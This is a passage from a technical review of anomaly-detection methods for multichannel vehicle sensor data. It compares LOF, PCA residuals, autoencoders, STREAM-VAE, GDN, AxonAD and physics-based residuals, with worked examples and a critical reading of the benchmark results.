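reach(p, o) = max(distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, distance from p to o)

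The local density of p is one divided by the average reachability distance to its k neighbours. LOF is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of p. A value near 1 means p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a large value means p is much more isolated than they are.

This comparison suits driving data, where points from motorway cruising are packed closely together and those from parking manoeuvres are scattered. A healthy parking manoeuvre lies far from its neighbours, but those neighbours also lie far from their own. In Goldstein and Dengel's test on handwritten digits with local anomalies of this kind, LOF reached an AUC-ROC of 0.99, compared with 0.77 for HBOS.

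LOF can detect a coordination fault because (1.5, −1.5) lies about 2 units from the centre of the healthy band. If healthy readings are typically 0.05 units from their own neighbours, the faulty reading's LOF is about 40. Adding channels lowers this score. If there are 19 channels and neighbouring healthy readings typically differ by 0.5 in each, the usual distance between neighbours is √(19 × 0.25), or about 2.2. The broken pair raises this distance only to about 3.0, because the other 17 channels still differ by their usual amounts. The LOF is then about 1.4, which may not stand out from healthy variation.

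Principal component analysis (PCA) approaches the problem from the opposite side, by modelling the relations themselves. It finds the directions along which the scaled channels vary most and keeps the first few. With those directions as the columns of a matrix P, the detector projects a reading x onto them and measures the part that is left over:

x̂ = PPᵀx

Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

In the two-channel example, the first direction is the line on which both channels are equal. The reading (1.5, 1.5) lies on this line, so Q is 0. The faulty reading (1.5, −1.5) projects to (0, 0), so Q is 4.5. Q averages 0.05 for healthy readings, so the principal-component residual clearly registers the fault. It relies on the low-variance directions, which Hojjati and colleagues discarded when they prepared their truck-engine data.

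PCA can only fit a flat surface, which doesn't match the steering relation. In a neutral-steering car, a given wheel angle produces 16 times as much lateral acceleration at 20 m/s as at 5 m/s. An engineer can sometimes get around this by adding a calculated channel, such as speed squared times wheel angle, which is proportional to lateral acceleration. But this again requires someone to know the relation beforehand.

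The table compares the scores in the example with results from Özer and colleagues, who ran all five types of detector on a vehicle recording. Random scoring on that recording gives an AUC-PR of 0.022.

| Detector | Score for (1.5, 1.5) | Score for (1.5, −1.5) | AUC-PR on the vehicle recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.064 |
| COPOD | 5.4 | Usually 2.8 | 0.035 |
| Isolation Forest | Lower | Higher | 0.041 |
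| LOF | About 1 | About 40 | 0.055 |
| PCA residual | 0 | 4.5 | 0.037 |

HBOS ranks first on the real recording even though it ignores every relation between channels. This is probably the recording in which Mercedes-Benz researchers called coordination breaks the dominant fault, since the length and number of channels match. If every anomaly broke only the correlations and left each channel's values as common as in normal data, HBOS would do no better than chance. Its AUC-PR of 0.064 is almost three times chance, so at least some of the anomalies must involve values that are rare in a single channel. All five results are low, though. Özer and colleagues also describe their PCA detector only as a "linear subspace" baseline, so it may not use the residual Q.

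### Reconstructing a window

A single row also cannot show that a channel has repeated the same value for five seconds, so the detector needs a window of consecutive rows. Joining a window's values into one input for LOF would make distances even less useful for separating anomalies from normal data, because 100 steps of 8 channels make 800 numbers. Neural networks are the usual alternative.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent representation, and the decoder tries to rebuild the window from it. Training on nominal data adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt window match the original. As Zhong and colleagues set out in their survey, the usual score is the mean squared error over the m steps of the window:

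score = (1/m) Σ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²

Here xₖ contains the measured values of all channels at step k, and x̂ₖ contains the rebuilt values. Healthy windows should be rebuilt more accurately than unusual ones because their regular patterns survive compression. PCA is a simple case, with one linear layer for compression and one for rebuilding.

*Deep Convolutional Autoencoder for Assessment of Anomalies in Multi-stream Sensor Data* (Geglio, Hedayati and colleagues, 2022) tested an autoencoder on 58 powertrain channels from Ford hybrid cars. The data covered 271 drives with new batteries and healthy parts, and 150 drives with older batteries and a faulty battery connection. The network compressed 12.8-second windows of about 7,400 values into 512 numbers. A threshold on the average reconstruction error separated all healthy drives from all faulty ones. Accuracy on individual windows was 97.4%.

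The comparison methods did worse. A nearest-neighbour distance method reached 89.7%. An autoencoder without convolutions reached 60.6%, less than the 64% or so that a detector would get by labelling every drive healthy. But these methods received only the average of each channel over a window, so they couldn't use patterns over time.

The faulty drives also differed from the healthy ones in battery age, because they came from powertrains about three years old. An aged battery has a higher internal resistance, so its voltage drops further at the same current, and the network may have responded to age as much as to the bad connection. The individual-window test also covered the entire dataset, including healthy drives used for training. The result shows that reconstruction error can separate two groups of drives that differ in battery age and condition, but it is unknown how well it would find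 a bad connection in a battery of the same age.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds probabilities. For each latent number, the encoder produces a mean and a variance, and the network draws a random value from that distribution. The decoder in turn produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each measured value. Training balances good reconstruction against a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, that keeps the latent distributions close to a standard one. The score is the negative log-likelihood, summed over the values in the window:

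score = ½ Σ [log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / σ²]

The score depends on both the error and the variance the decoder predicts. An error of 1 adds 11.8 to the score if the predicted standard deviation is 0.2, but only 1.4 if it is 1. A large variance learned to cover occasional rough driving can therefore hide real faults.

### Why a good reconstruction can hide a fault

A reconstruction network receives the values it has to reproduce, so it may copy a fault as accurately as a normal reading. With a single latent number, a linear autoencoder for the two-channel example can only produce points on the line where both channels are equal, so it rebuilds the faulty reading (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), with a large error. With two latent numbers, it can store each channel separately and rebuild any pair perfectly. The fault then scores zero, the same as a healthy reading.

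Larger networks can do the same with whole curves. A window might contain the steering angle of a sharp bend and the lateral acceleration of a gentle one. The network has learned both kinds of curve from healthy drives. If the latent representation has enough capacity to describe them independently, the decoder can reconstruct each accurately even though they have never occurred together. Training does not prevent this, because healthy data contain no mismatched pairs that would teach the network to reconstruct them badly. Zhong and colleagues note that standard autoencoders often generalise too well and accidentally reconstruct anomalous inputs.

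The likelihood score does not solve the problem, because it also adds up separate terms for each channel. A lost relation between channels can raise the score only by making the decoder's expected values wrong. A smaller latent representation would force the network to use relations between channels, but if it is too small, the network will reconstruct healthy windows poorly too. The KL penalty also limits how much the latent numbers can store, so how easily a VAE can copy its input depends on more than how many of them there are.

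### Forecasting the next values

A forecasting detector cannot copy its input, because it has to predict values that it has not yet received. It takes the last m steps and predicts the next p. Zhong and colleagues give the score as the mean squared difference between the forecast and what then happens:

score = (1/p) Σ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²

where the sum now runs over the p future steps.

A forecast can still miss a lasting coordination fault. Most vehicle signals change little in a tenth of a second, so repeating the last value is often a good forecast. If an accelerometer suddenly starts to read 2.6 m/s² too low, the forecast is wrong at first. A few steps later, the low readings are part of the recent history and the network can continue them accurately, so the score returns to normal while the sensor is still faulty. A forecaster that learned to use the steering angle might keep predicting the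 correct acceleration, but training doesn't ensure that it learns this if the sensor's own past readings are easier to predict from.

Harmless changes of mode cause the opposite problem, a large forecast error in a healthy car. Suppose an automatic upshift lowers engine speed from 3,000 to 2,000 rpm in 0.3 seconds. At ten samples a second, engine speed drops by about 330 rpm per step. The earlier signals may not show when the gearbox will shift. If the forecaster is usually within 30 rpm but misses the shift, its error is about 11 times larger than normal, and its squared error is about 120 times larger. *STREAM-VAE* warns that forecast errors can overreact to such mode changes unless the model explicitly includes the operating mode.

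Adding the gear command as a channel removes much of this prediction error, but only if the forecaster receives the command before the shift. Another option is to raise the error threshold during shifts, but this would make the detector less sensitive to faulty downshifts like those described earlier in the Ford pickups.

### How STREAM-VAE works

STREAM-VAE is a variational autoencoder that separates slow changes from fast ones. The STREAM-VAE paper argues that a single latent process handling both will either smooth out short spikes or widen the expected variance to cover slow drifts, and that both make normal and abnormal windows harder to tell apart. The network processes a window in six steps.

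1. A recurrent network processes the scaled window of 100 steps and 8 channels in both directions, so the features for each step depend on what comes before and after it. From these features, the encoder produces 64 latent numbers for each time step.

2. The network calculates exponential moving averages of the features and of the latent numbers. Each new average is α times the old average plus (1 − α) times the new value. The network learns α during training, starting at 0.9. With that value, a sudden step is about 65% absorbed into the average after 10 samples and 88% after 20.

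3. Two attention paths process the slow and fast parts. Attention forms a weighted average over time steps, and the weights depend on how well the "query" of one step matches the "keys" of the others. The slow path computes its queries and keys from changes in the moving average of the features, and averages the smoothed latent numbers. The fast path uses the difference between the current values and their moving averages. A learned gate then blends the two results at each step.

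4. A second recurrent network begins the reconstruction. For each channel, several "experts" propose an expected value, and the network mixes the proposals with weights that can change at every step. The purpose is to follow a harmless mode change by shifting weight from one expert to another instead of widening the variance.

5. An event residual adds short transients to the expected value. The network derives them from the change in the latent numbers between successive steps, and sets small ones to zero by soft-thresholding. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 2.0 becomes 1.5.

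6. The decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each value, and the score is the negative log-likelihood given above. All experts share one variance, so that the variance cannot grow to absorb a spike.

The training loss combines this likelihood with the KL penalty, a penalty on large event residuals and a term that discourages the network from using only one expert.

The event residual is an odd addition to a fault detector because it is meant to reconstruct brief deviations well, and a spike that the decoder reconstructs well adds less to the score. The researchers argue that this keeps scores low and stable in normal driving, which also includes sudden pedal presses. This could help if the residual fits harmless spikes better than faulty ones.

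Their own analysis raises the same doubt about coordination faults. They removed parts of the network and measured how much the reconstruction error rose for each type of anomaly. Both attention paths clearly reduced the error on correlation breaks but contributed little on normal windows. The researchers present this as an improvement, although detection would work better if the network reconstructed normal windows well and correlation breaks badly. The analysis does not settle whether the paths make such faults harder to find, because it uses squared error instead of the likelihood score and gives no detection rates by anomaly type.

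### The test on vehicle data

The test recording contains 40,000 records from several days of driving by a fleet of test vehicles. It has eight channels: brake torque, battery current, two versions of accelerator pedal position, steering-wheel speed, vehicle speed and the speeds of two wheels. A simulator injected the six fault patterns described earlier, which made 3,574 records (8.94%) anomalous. Random scoring would therefore give an AUC-PR of about 0.089. The researchers tuned each model in 20 trials and then trained it five times from different random starting points.

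| Detector | Main idea | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM-VAE | Slow and fast reconstruction | 0.532 | 0.755 |
| GDN | Graph of related channels | 0.498 | 0.744 |
| TFT-Residual | Forecast error | 0.479 | 0.750 |
| MA-VAE | VAE with attention | 0.451 | 0.743 |
| SIS-VAE | VAE with smoothing | 0.380 | 0.753 |
| OmniAnomaly | Recurrent VAE | 0.346 | 0.686 |
| Isolation Forest | Random cuts | 0.133 | 0.610 |

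Four other neural detectors scored between 0.120 and 0.258 on AUC-PR. STREAM-VAE has the highest average, but its lead over GDN is 0.034, close to the standard deviation of 0.030 in its own results across training runs. The top five detectors have nearly equal AUC-ROC scores. On a public dataset of computer-server measurements, STREAM-VAE reached an AUC-PR of 0.430, against 0.462 for the best detector.

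The gap to Isolation Forest is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. Isolation Forest scored only slightly above random, which suggests that injected faults within the valid range are hard to find without using sample order. The forecasting detector came third despite the researchers' concerns about mode changes. The eight channels include neither engine speed nor gear, so the test may have contained little of the disturbance that a gear change causes.

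Some of the injected faults would also be easy to catch with a hand-written rule. The recording has two pedal positions and three speed channels, so a fault in one wheel-speed reading would make it differ from the other two speed signals. The researchers did not test such a rule for comparison, so the benefit of a neural network over a few consistency checks is unclear.

The way windows were labeled may have worsened every detector's results. A 100-step window is labeled anomalous only if its last step is anomalous. After an injected fault ends, up to 99 further windows still contain part of it but are labeled normal. If a detector correctly gives those windows high anomaly scores, the evaluation counts them as false positives.

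The researchers also report an F1 score of 0.794 for STREAM-VAE at a fixed threshold, after "point adjustment", which credits a detector with an entire fault if it flags any step of it. The AUC-PR is more useful than this kind of F1 score, which Zhong and colleagues strongly advise against because even random scores can do well on long faults.

### Two results that do not fit

The STREAM-VAE paper includes an ablation study, which removes or simplifies parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones matter. The full model has an AUC-PR of 0.309 in that study, compared with 0.532 in the main test, and an AUC-ROC of 0.664 instead of 0.755. Both sets of results are averages over five runs on the automotive dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With an AUC-PR of 0.309, STREAM-VAE would rank below GDN, the forecaster and three of the older VAEs.

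The ablation may have used other settings or shorter training. The researchers label a version with four experts "small" there but write elsewhere that two to four experts are enough, which hints at a different setup. The unexplained gap between the two full models is 0.223, about four times the largest loss from altering the network, which was 0.055 when only the fast attention path remained.

The ablation results support the slow path most clearly. With only the slow path, the AUC-PR was 0.297, close to the full model's 0.309. With only the fast path, it was 0.254, lower than the 0.279 the network reached with no attention at all. Removing the event residual changed the AUC-PR by 0.006, far less than the variation between runs. Removing the mixture of experts lowered it more, to 0.275, but also with considerable variation. The researchers conclude that their gains come from the design as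 a whole, but these results are weak evidence for including the separate fast path or the event residual.

The second problem is with "Recall@1%", which the researchers define as the share of anomalies found when 1% of normal windows raise a false alarm. STREAM-VAE and the forecaster both scored 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.000, and GDN scored 0.109. It would be strange for three such different detectors to find almost exactly the same share of anomalies.

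A different definition would explain the agreement. If each detector flags the 1% of windows with the highest scores, it flags about 400 of 40,000. Its recall then cannot exceed about 0.112, because it can find at most 400 of the 3,574 anomalous windows. The three best detectors would be close to that maximum, and about 98% of the windows they flag would be anomalous.

The AUC-PR also points to this reading. If the false-positive rate were really 1%, there would be about 364 false positives alongside 393 correct detections, giving a precision of 52%. Precision normally falls as a detector lowers its threshold to find more faults, so an average precision of 53% over the whole curve would require recall to rise sharply just after the 1% mark.

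The paper's text and its numbers therefore probably describe different measures. If the top-1% reading is right, STREAM-VAE's highest scores are very reliable on this dataset, but so are those of GDN and the forecaster, so the measure cannot distinguish the three. The share of faults that STREAM-VAE finds at a 1% false-positive rate would then be higher than 0.110, but the paper does not report it.

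## Detectors that test whether signals still agree with each other

A reconstruction or forecasting network uses the relations between channels only where they reduce its training error, so it can miss a fault that breaks a relation. Other detectors score these relations more directly, using either equations written by engineers or a network that learns which channels help predict each other. AxonAD, the Mercedes-Benz detector mentioned earlier, forecasts a quantity inside its attention network.

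### Physical models and their residuals

The Camry's paired pedal sensors are an example of hardware redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same quantity and a rule compares them. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a study of a turbocharged petrol engine, contrasts this with analytical redundancy, in which equations replace the extra sensor. The bicycle-model check on lateral acceleration uses analytical redundancy.

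The residual of such an equation should be zero in a healthy system. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022), which applies the idea to an X-ray laser, notes that unmeasurable disturbances always keep the residual slightly away from zero. A statistical test is therefore needed to determine when the deviation is large enough to count as a fault.

The bicycle formula compares values at a single moment. Relations that develop over time need an observer or a parity equation. Take a car's speed v and its forward acceleration a, both sampled every Δt = 0.1 seconds. In a healthy car

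v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k)Δt

An observer runs this equation alongside the car and corrects its own estimate v̂ by a fraction L of the latest error:

r(k) = v(k) − v̂(k)

v̂(k+1) = v̂(k) + a(k)Δt + L·r(k)

*Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), a paper on small power sources, gives the same structure for systems with many internal states. The designer has to choose L so that errors in the estimate shrink to zero.

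Suppose the speed channel freezes at 20 m/s while the car brakes at 3 m/s². With L = 0.2, the residual reaches 1.0 m/s after half a second and levels off at 1.5 m/s. Once braking ends, it shrinks by a fifth at every step and falls to 0.16 m/s within a second, because the observer's estimate moves towards the speed reading even though that reading is still wrong. A smaller L makes the residual last longer, but it also lets harmless errors build up. A road with a 1% slope changes the accelerometer reading by about 0.1 m/s², which causes a lasting residual of 0.05 m/s at L = 0.2 and 0.5 m/s at L = 0.02.

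A parity equation keeps no running estimate. It combines a block of measurements so that the unknown starting state cancels out. Over one second, this gives

r(k) = v(k) − v(k−10) − Δt·[a(k−10) + … + a(k−1)]

For the frozen speed channel, the measured change is zero and the accelerations add up to −3 m/s, so the residual is 3 m/s. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals and their application to data-driven fault detection* (2026) gives the general form

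r = P(y − Tu), with PO = 0

where y contains the measured outputs in the block and u the known inputs. T describes how the inputs affect the outputs, and O how the starting state does. In the speed example, O is a column of ones, and P is a row with −1 at the start, 1 at the end and zeros in between.

The parity residual also returns to zero one second after the braking stops. Both equations describe only changes in speed, so neither can detect a reading that is wrong by a constant amount, though a comparison with the wheel speeds could. The faults a physical check can find therefore depend on which relations an engineer has modelled.

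Physical equations already account for driving context. The bicycle model, for example, includes speed, so there is no need to learn from data how speed changes the steering response. It also needs no fault examples, and its residual is in units an engineer can interpret. But its parameters vary with load and tyres, and building a sufficiently accurate physical model can take a long time (Jung, 2019, *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*).

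Jung's alternative takes the structure of the equations from physics and trains neural networks on fault-free data to learn the rest. In a simulation, the resulting residuals could locate faults that were absent from training. *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation* (Jung, Ng and colleagues, 2018) pairs physical residuals with learned classifiers and tests the design on data from a combustion engine.

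Relations learned entirely from data can fail where there is little data. In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) used 217 steady operating points from a 12-litre truck engine to fit a quadratic formula for each of five sensors. Each formula predicts one sensor's reading from engine speed, torque and the other sensors. They then tested the formulas on groups of 20 operating points at engine speeds left out of the fitting.

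The system raised an alarm for 80.0% of the groups with an injected fault and for 6.8% of the healthy ones. Nearly all the false alarms came from one of the seven sets of held-out speeds, so the learned relations held at most new speeds but failed at a few. The test did not include acceleration or gear changes, which would be harder to handle.

### A learned graph of sensors

The Graph Deviation Network (GDN) learns which sensors to use to predict each of the others. Deng and Hooi designed it for installations such as water-treatment plants, which have too many sensors for a person to watch (*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, 2021).

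GDN gives every sensor a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts these lists during training. Sensors that behave alike should end up with similar embeddings. The network links each sensor i to the k sensors whose embeddings are most similar to its own, and these links form the graph. To forecast the next reading, it combines the recent readings xᵢ of sensor i with those of its neighbours:

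zᵢ = ReLU(αᵢᵢWxᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼWxⱼ)

The matrix W is the same for all sensors, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The attention weights α set how much each neighbour contributes, and the network recalculates them for every window. Further layers convert the result into a forecast ŝᵢ. GDN then scales each sensor's forecast error and takes the largest one:

aᵢ(t) = (|sᵢ(t) − ŝᵢ(t)| − medianᵢ) / IQRᵢ

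A(t) = maxᵢ aᵢ(t)

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the band that contains the middle half of the errors. Taking the maximum means 18 healthy channels cannot dilute an error in the nineteenth, as they did in the LOF example. But one channel with occasional large errors can cause most of the false alarms.

Deng and Hooi tested GDN on staged attacks in two water test beds with 51 and 127 channels. It reached F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.57, against 0.77 and 0.37 for the next best detector. One attack, effectively a coordination fault, fed false but normal-looking values into a flow sensor. GDN had learned that the flow and the status of its valve rise together, so it forecast a rise in the valve signal. When the valve signal did not change, its forecast error became the highest in the plant.

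The benefit of the graph is less certain. When Deng and Hooi linked every sensor to every other, the F1 scores fell only to 0.78 and 0.51. In *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026) compared GDN with a GRU, a recurrent network without a graph. Their main measure, VUS-PR, resembles AUC-PR but averages over different tolerances around the edges of each labelled fault. On the smaller water test bed, the GRU scored 0.77 and GDN 0.73. Replacing GDN's learned graph with a random one lowered its score only to 0.70, and using a graph based on the plant's actual layout raised it to 0.75. On data from a mobile-phone operator, which have no physical layout, the random graph did slightly better than the learned one.

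Bello and colleagues conclude that graph networks improve detection, but their figures offer little support for this. They argue more convincingly that a graph based on the plant's layout helps locate faults.

### Why driving context causes trouble

GDN's list of neighbours stays fixed after training. This suits a plant where a pipe always connects the same valve to the same flow meter, but in a car, relations such as the one between steering angle and lateral acceleration change with speed. GDN can change its attention weights between windows, but it has to learn from the training data when a neighbour stops being informative. *STREAM-VAE* describes GDN as strong on correlation anomalies but liable to perform worse when relations between channels depend on context.

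According to *DyEdgeGAT* (Zhao and Fink, 2023), most graph detectors use one set of links between sensors for a whole time window, so they cannot follow a relation that changes within it. They can also mistake a new operating condition for a fault, because both alter the relations between sensors. DyEdgeGAT therefore recalculates the strength of the links at every time step and uses control settings and outside conditions as context for predicting the other signals.

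In a car, the context could include pedal position, gear and steering angle. The method assumes that faults mostly do not affect these channels, which would be false if someone had refitted the steering-angle sensor off-centre.

Zhao and Fink tested DyEdgeGAT on synthetic data in which the relations between signals changed by varying amounts. It reached an average AUC-ROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a recurrent autoencoder and 0.78 for GDN. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. A small network that predicted the measurements from the control signals, without using a graph or any history, also scored 0.78. DyEdgeGAT's advantage was clearest when the relation had changed by only 5 or 10%.

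GDN performed very differently in the two Mercedes-Benz tests. It came second in the *STREAM-VAE* test, with an AUC-PR of 0.498 on eight channels with injected faults, but scored 0.052 in the AxonAD test. The tests used different recordings. The *STREAM-VAE* test also tuned each detector on the vehicle data, while the AxonAD test used settings chosen entirely on public data from elsewhere. It is unclear how much of GDN's poor AxonAD result comes from changing couplings and how much from unsuitable settings.

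### Queries in an attention network

AxonAD monitors a part of the attention calculation called the query. An attention layer turns each time step into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. As Gros (2024), in *Reorganizing attention-space geometry with expressive attention*, explains, the layer usually compares queries and keys by their scalar product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts these products into positive weights that sum to one:

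wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query of step i, kⱼ is the key of step j, and d is the number of entries in each. If the scaled products for three steps are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer uses these weights to average the values, so a step's query determines which other steps contribute to its output. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, using separate "heads" with their own queries.

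AxonAD relies on the idea that queries change predictably during healthy driving. If steering and lateral acceleration stop moving together, the query should change in an unexpected way, even though both channels stay in range.

### How AxonAD scores a window

*Surprised by Attention* describes a network that takes windows of 100 steps. It converts the 19 channel values at each step into 128 numbers, adds a learned marker for the step's position in the window, and rescales the result. From this it calculates a 16-entry query for each of eight attention heads, then runs two calculations in parallel.

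The reconstruction path applies attention over the whole window, so it can use both earlier and later steps to rebuild each one. Its score, d_rec, is the mean squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder.

In the prediction path, the network shifts the sequence by one step, so the forecast for step 80 can use only steps up to 79. A convolutional network then predicts the eight queries of the next step, not the channel values themselves.

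The predicted queries need something to match. If the target came directly from the network in training, it would shift with every update. AxonAD therefore keeps a second copy of the encoder, which follows the first one more slowly:

θ_target ← 0.9·θ_target + 0.1·θ_online

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in each copy. Training changes the online copy to reduce both the reconstruction error and the difference between predicted and target queries. It measures the query difference on about half the steps, chosen in continuous blocks.

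When scoring, AxonAD compares the predicted query q̂ with the target query q at each of the last 10 steps, for all eight heads:

d_q = (1/80) Σ [1 − q̂·q / (‖q̂‖‖q‖)]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two queries. The mismatch is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. Their lengths do not affect it, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a mismatch of 0.

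The two scores have different scales, so AxonAD standardises each one with its median and interquartile range on fault-free training windows, and adds them:

S = (d_rec − median_rec) / IQR_rec + (d_q − median_q) / IQR_q

For example, suppose d_rec has a median of 0.20 and an interquartile range of 0.10, while d_q has a median of 0.05 and an interquartile range of 0.02. A window with d_rec = 0.40 and d_q = 0.11 scores 2 + 3 = 5, so two moderately unusual results can add up to an alarm. But a score below its median contributes a negative amount, so a window that is very easy to reconstruct can partly offset a query mismatch.

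### What the query mismatch measures

The model computes the target query at each step before attention, using only the channel values at that step and its position in the window. The mismatch is therefore a forecast error on learned mixtures of the channels rather than on the channels themselves. If a mixture contains the difference between steering angle and lateral acceleration, a coordination fault can change that mixture sharply. But a spike in one channel also changes the query, so a large mismatch does not by itself indicate a broken relation.

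Long faults cause the same difficulty as in other forecasting detectors. The predictor's three-value convolutions, with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, cover 31 steps of history if there is one layer for each gap. The typical fault in the vehicle recording lasts 108 steps, so the predictor would have only faulty history for most of it.

### Results on vehicle data and public data

The vehicle recording has 80,000 time steps and 19 channels. The researchers trained AxonAD on the first half, which has no labelled faults, and tested it on the second, which has 30 fault intervals. They compared it with 29 other detectors and averaged the results over four training runs. The table shows a selection of the results. Event-F1 is an F1 score that counts each fault interval once for recall, regardless of its length.

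| Detector | Main idea | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC | Event-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxonAD | Reconstruction and query forecast | 0.285 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| SIS-VAE | VAE with smoothing | 0.128 | 0.586 | 0.231 |
| KNN | Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.085 | 0.563 | 0.231 |
| LSTM-AD | Recurrent forecast | 0.082 | 0.651 | 0.255 |
| TFT-Residual | Attention-based forecast | 0.071 | 0.644 | 0.164 |
| HBOS | Histogram for each channel | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.171 |
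| GDN | Graph of related channels | 0.052 | 0.547 | 0.115 |

AxonAD's AUC-PR is more than twice the next best, and the gap is far larger than the variation between training runs. GDN did little better than random scoring, which would reach an AUC-PR of about 0.044 on the test half, twice its figure for the whole recording. The Event-F1 scores are optimistic for all detectors because the evaluation uses the fault labels to pick the best threshold for each one. *STREAM-VAE*, from the same research group, is missing from the comparison.

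The researchers also tested AxonAD on 180 public series from 17 datasets. It had the highest average AUC-PR, 0.437, ahead of OmniAnomaly at 0.372. AxonAD did better than OmniAnomaly on about two-thirds of the series, but the median difference was only 0.019, so its average lead comes largely from a minority of series with big gains. A convolutional forecasting network had a higher average Event-F1 than AxonAD, 0.643 against 0.600.

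### What happens when parts are removed

The ablation study used 20 public series, the same ones on which the researchers had chosen the settings.

| Version | AUC-PR | Event-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AxonAD | 0.558 | 0.773 |
| Reconstruction score only | 0.511 | 0.656 |
| Query score only | 0.413 | 0.683 |
| Squared distance between queries instead of cosine | 0.513 | 0.652 |
| No slow target copy | 0.534 | 0.722 |
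| Slower target copy (0.99 instead of 0.9) | 0.510 | 0.700 |
| Forecast 25 steps ahead instead of 1 | 0.502 | 0.676 |
| Forecast keys instead of queries | 0.405 | 0.622 |

The reconstruction score accounts for most of the AUC-PR. Adding the query score raises AUC-PR by 0.047 and has a larger effect on Event-F1. The query score alone also achieves a higher Event-F1 than the reconstruction score alone. This suggests that the query score helps find additional fault intervals but ranks individual time steps poorly.

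The AUC-PR gain is fragile. Using a slower target copy removes all of it, leaving the combined detector level with reconstruction alone. The default settings also score 0.558 in the ablation table but no more than 0.537 in a separate test of how many final steps to average, an unexplained difference almost half as large as the gain from adding queries. Choosing the settings on these 20 series also favours the full version over its variants.

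The combined score had a higher average than either single score, but it beat the better of the two in only 8 of the 20 series. Suppose, for example, that reconstruction scores 0.7 on one series and 0.3 on another, the queries score 0.3 and 0.7, and the combination scores 0.6 on both. The combination never beats the better single score, but it averages 0.6 while each single score averages 0.5. The higher average is useful in practice because nobody knows beforehand which score will work better, but it is weaker evidence that the two scores regularly reveal more together than either does alone.

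### Do coordination faults explain the lead?

The researchers attribute AxonAD's large lead on the vehicle recording to coordination breaks. Results from the 20 tuning series give this some indirect support. Among windows with a fault, 19% had a high query mismatch and a low reconstruction error, while 9.5% had the reverse. Attention weights also tended to change more when query deviations were larger. The query score therefore responds to some windows that reconstruction misses, but those windows may not contain coordination breaks.

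The main gap is that *Surprised by Attention* does not report vehicle results by fault type, so AxonAD could have gained its lead on spikes, flatlines or level shifts. The study also has no ablation on the vehicle recording, so we don't know how much of the 0.285 comes from queries. Reconstruction alone might beat the other detectors.

The way the benchmark aligns scores adds to the doubt. It assigns each window's score to its centre, 49 steps before the end, while the query mismatch comes from the last 10 steps. A mismatch at the start of a fault therefore appears 40 to 49 steps too early, where it counts as a false alarm. This should reduce the query score's contribution to AUC-PR, especially for short faults. Either the queries helped despite the misalignment, or reconstruction accounted for most of the result.

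The other detectors' results do not fit the explanation well either. HBOS ignores relations between signals, yet it had a higher AUC-PR than GDN, 0.064 against 0.052. GDN should have had the advantage if broken relations dominated the recording. Poor settings for GDN could explain its lower score, but they could also explain part of AxonAD's lead. The researchers checked that the vehicle data were statistically typical of the public data used for tuning, and they applied the same tuning rule to every detector, but settings can still transfer better for one design than for another.

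A direct test would replace one channel in a healthy window with the same channel from another healthy drive. Each channel would keep its normal values and movement over time, and only the relation between channels would break. Comparing the full detector with its reconstruction score alone on such windows would show whether the queries help detect coordination faults. The joins between the two drives would have to lie outside the window, since a sudden jump would be easy to detect.

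### Replication and comparison with physical models

No independent group appears to have published a replication. The researchers have released the code, so others can repeat the tests on the public series, but not those on the vehicle recording, which is proprietary.

The 29 methods compared with AxonAD also include no physical model. A bicycle model can check the motivating example, a steering command without the expected lateral response, so a few hand-written residuals might match or beat AxonAD on faults in those channels.

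The closest thing to a common test is a fault-diagnosis benchmark from Linköping University, based on a combustion engine. Its signals include air flow, engine speed, throttle position and intake pressure. *LiU-ICE Industrial Fault Diagnosis Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander) lists time to detection, accuracy in identifying the fault and computing time among the criteria for a 2024 competition. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) presents six solutions. *Surprised by Attention* reports no result on this benchmark.

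A fair comparison would give AxonAD and the physical residuals the same channels and allow both the same number of false alarms. It would also report each fault separately, because residuals cover only the relations someone has modelled. An average over all 19 channels could hide that residuals work better for steering while AxonAD finds faults elsewhere.

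## From anomaly score to alarm and likely cause

AxonAD gives each window a score such as 5 or 7, but a driver or a workshop needs a yes or no. An engineer has to choose a threshold, usually without recorded faults to test it on. The threshold determines how often healthy cars raise alarms. After an alarm, someone still has to find out whether any part is faulty and, if so, which one.

### Thresholds from healthy driving

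The simplest method is to run the detector on healthy drives it was not trained on and use the highest score as the threshold. *DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025) explains that later healthy drives should rarely score higher. Using training drives would set the threshold too low because the model reproduces them more accurately than new ones. A single unnoticed fault in the drives used can set the threshold too high. If one drive with a leaking pedal circuit scores 40 and all the others stay below 12, the threshold is 40.

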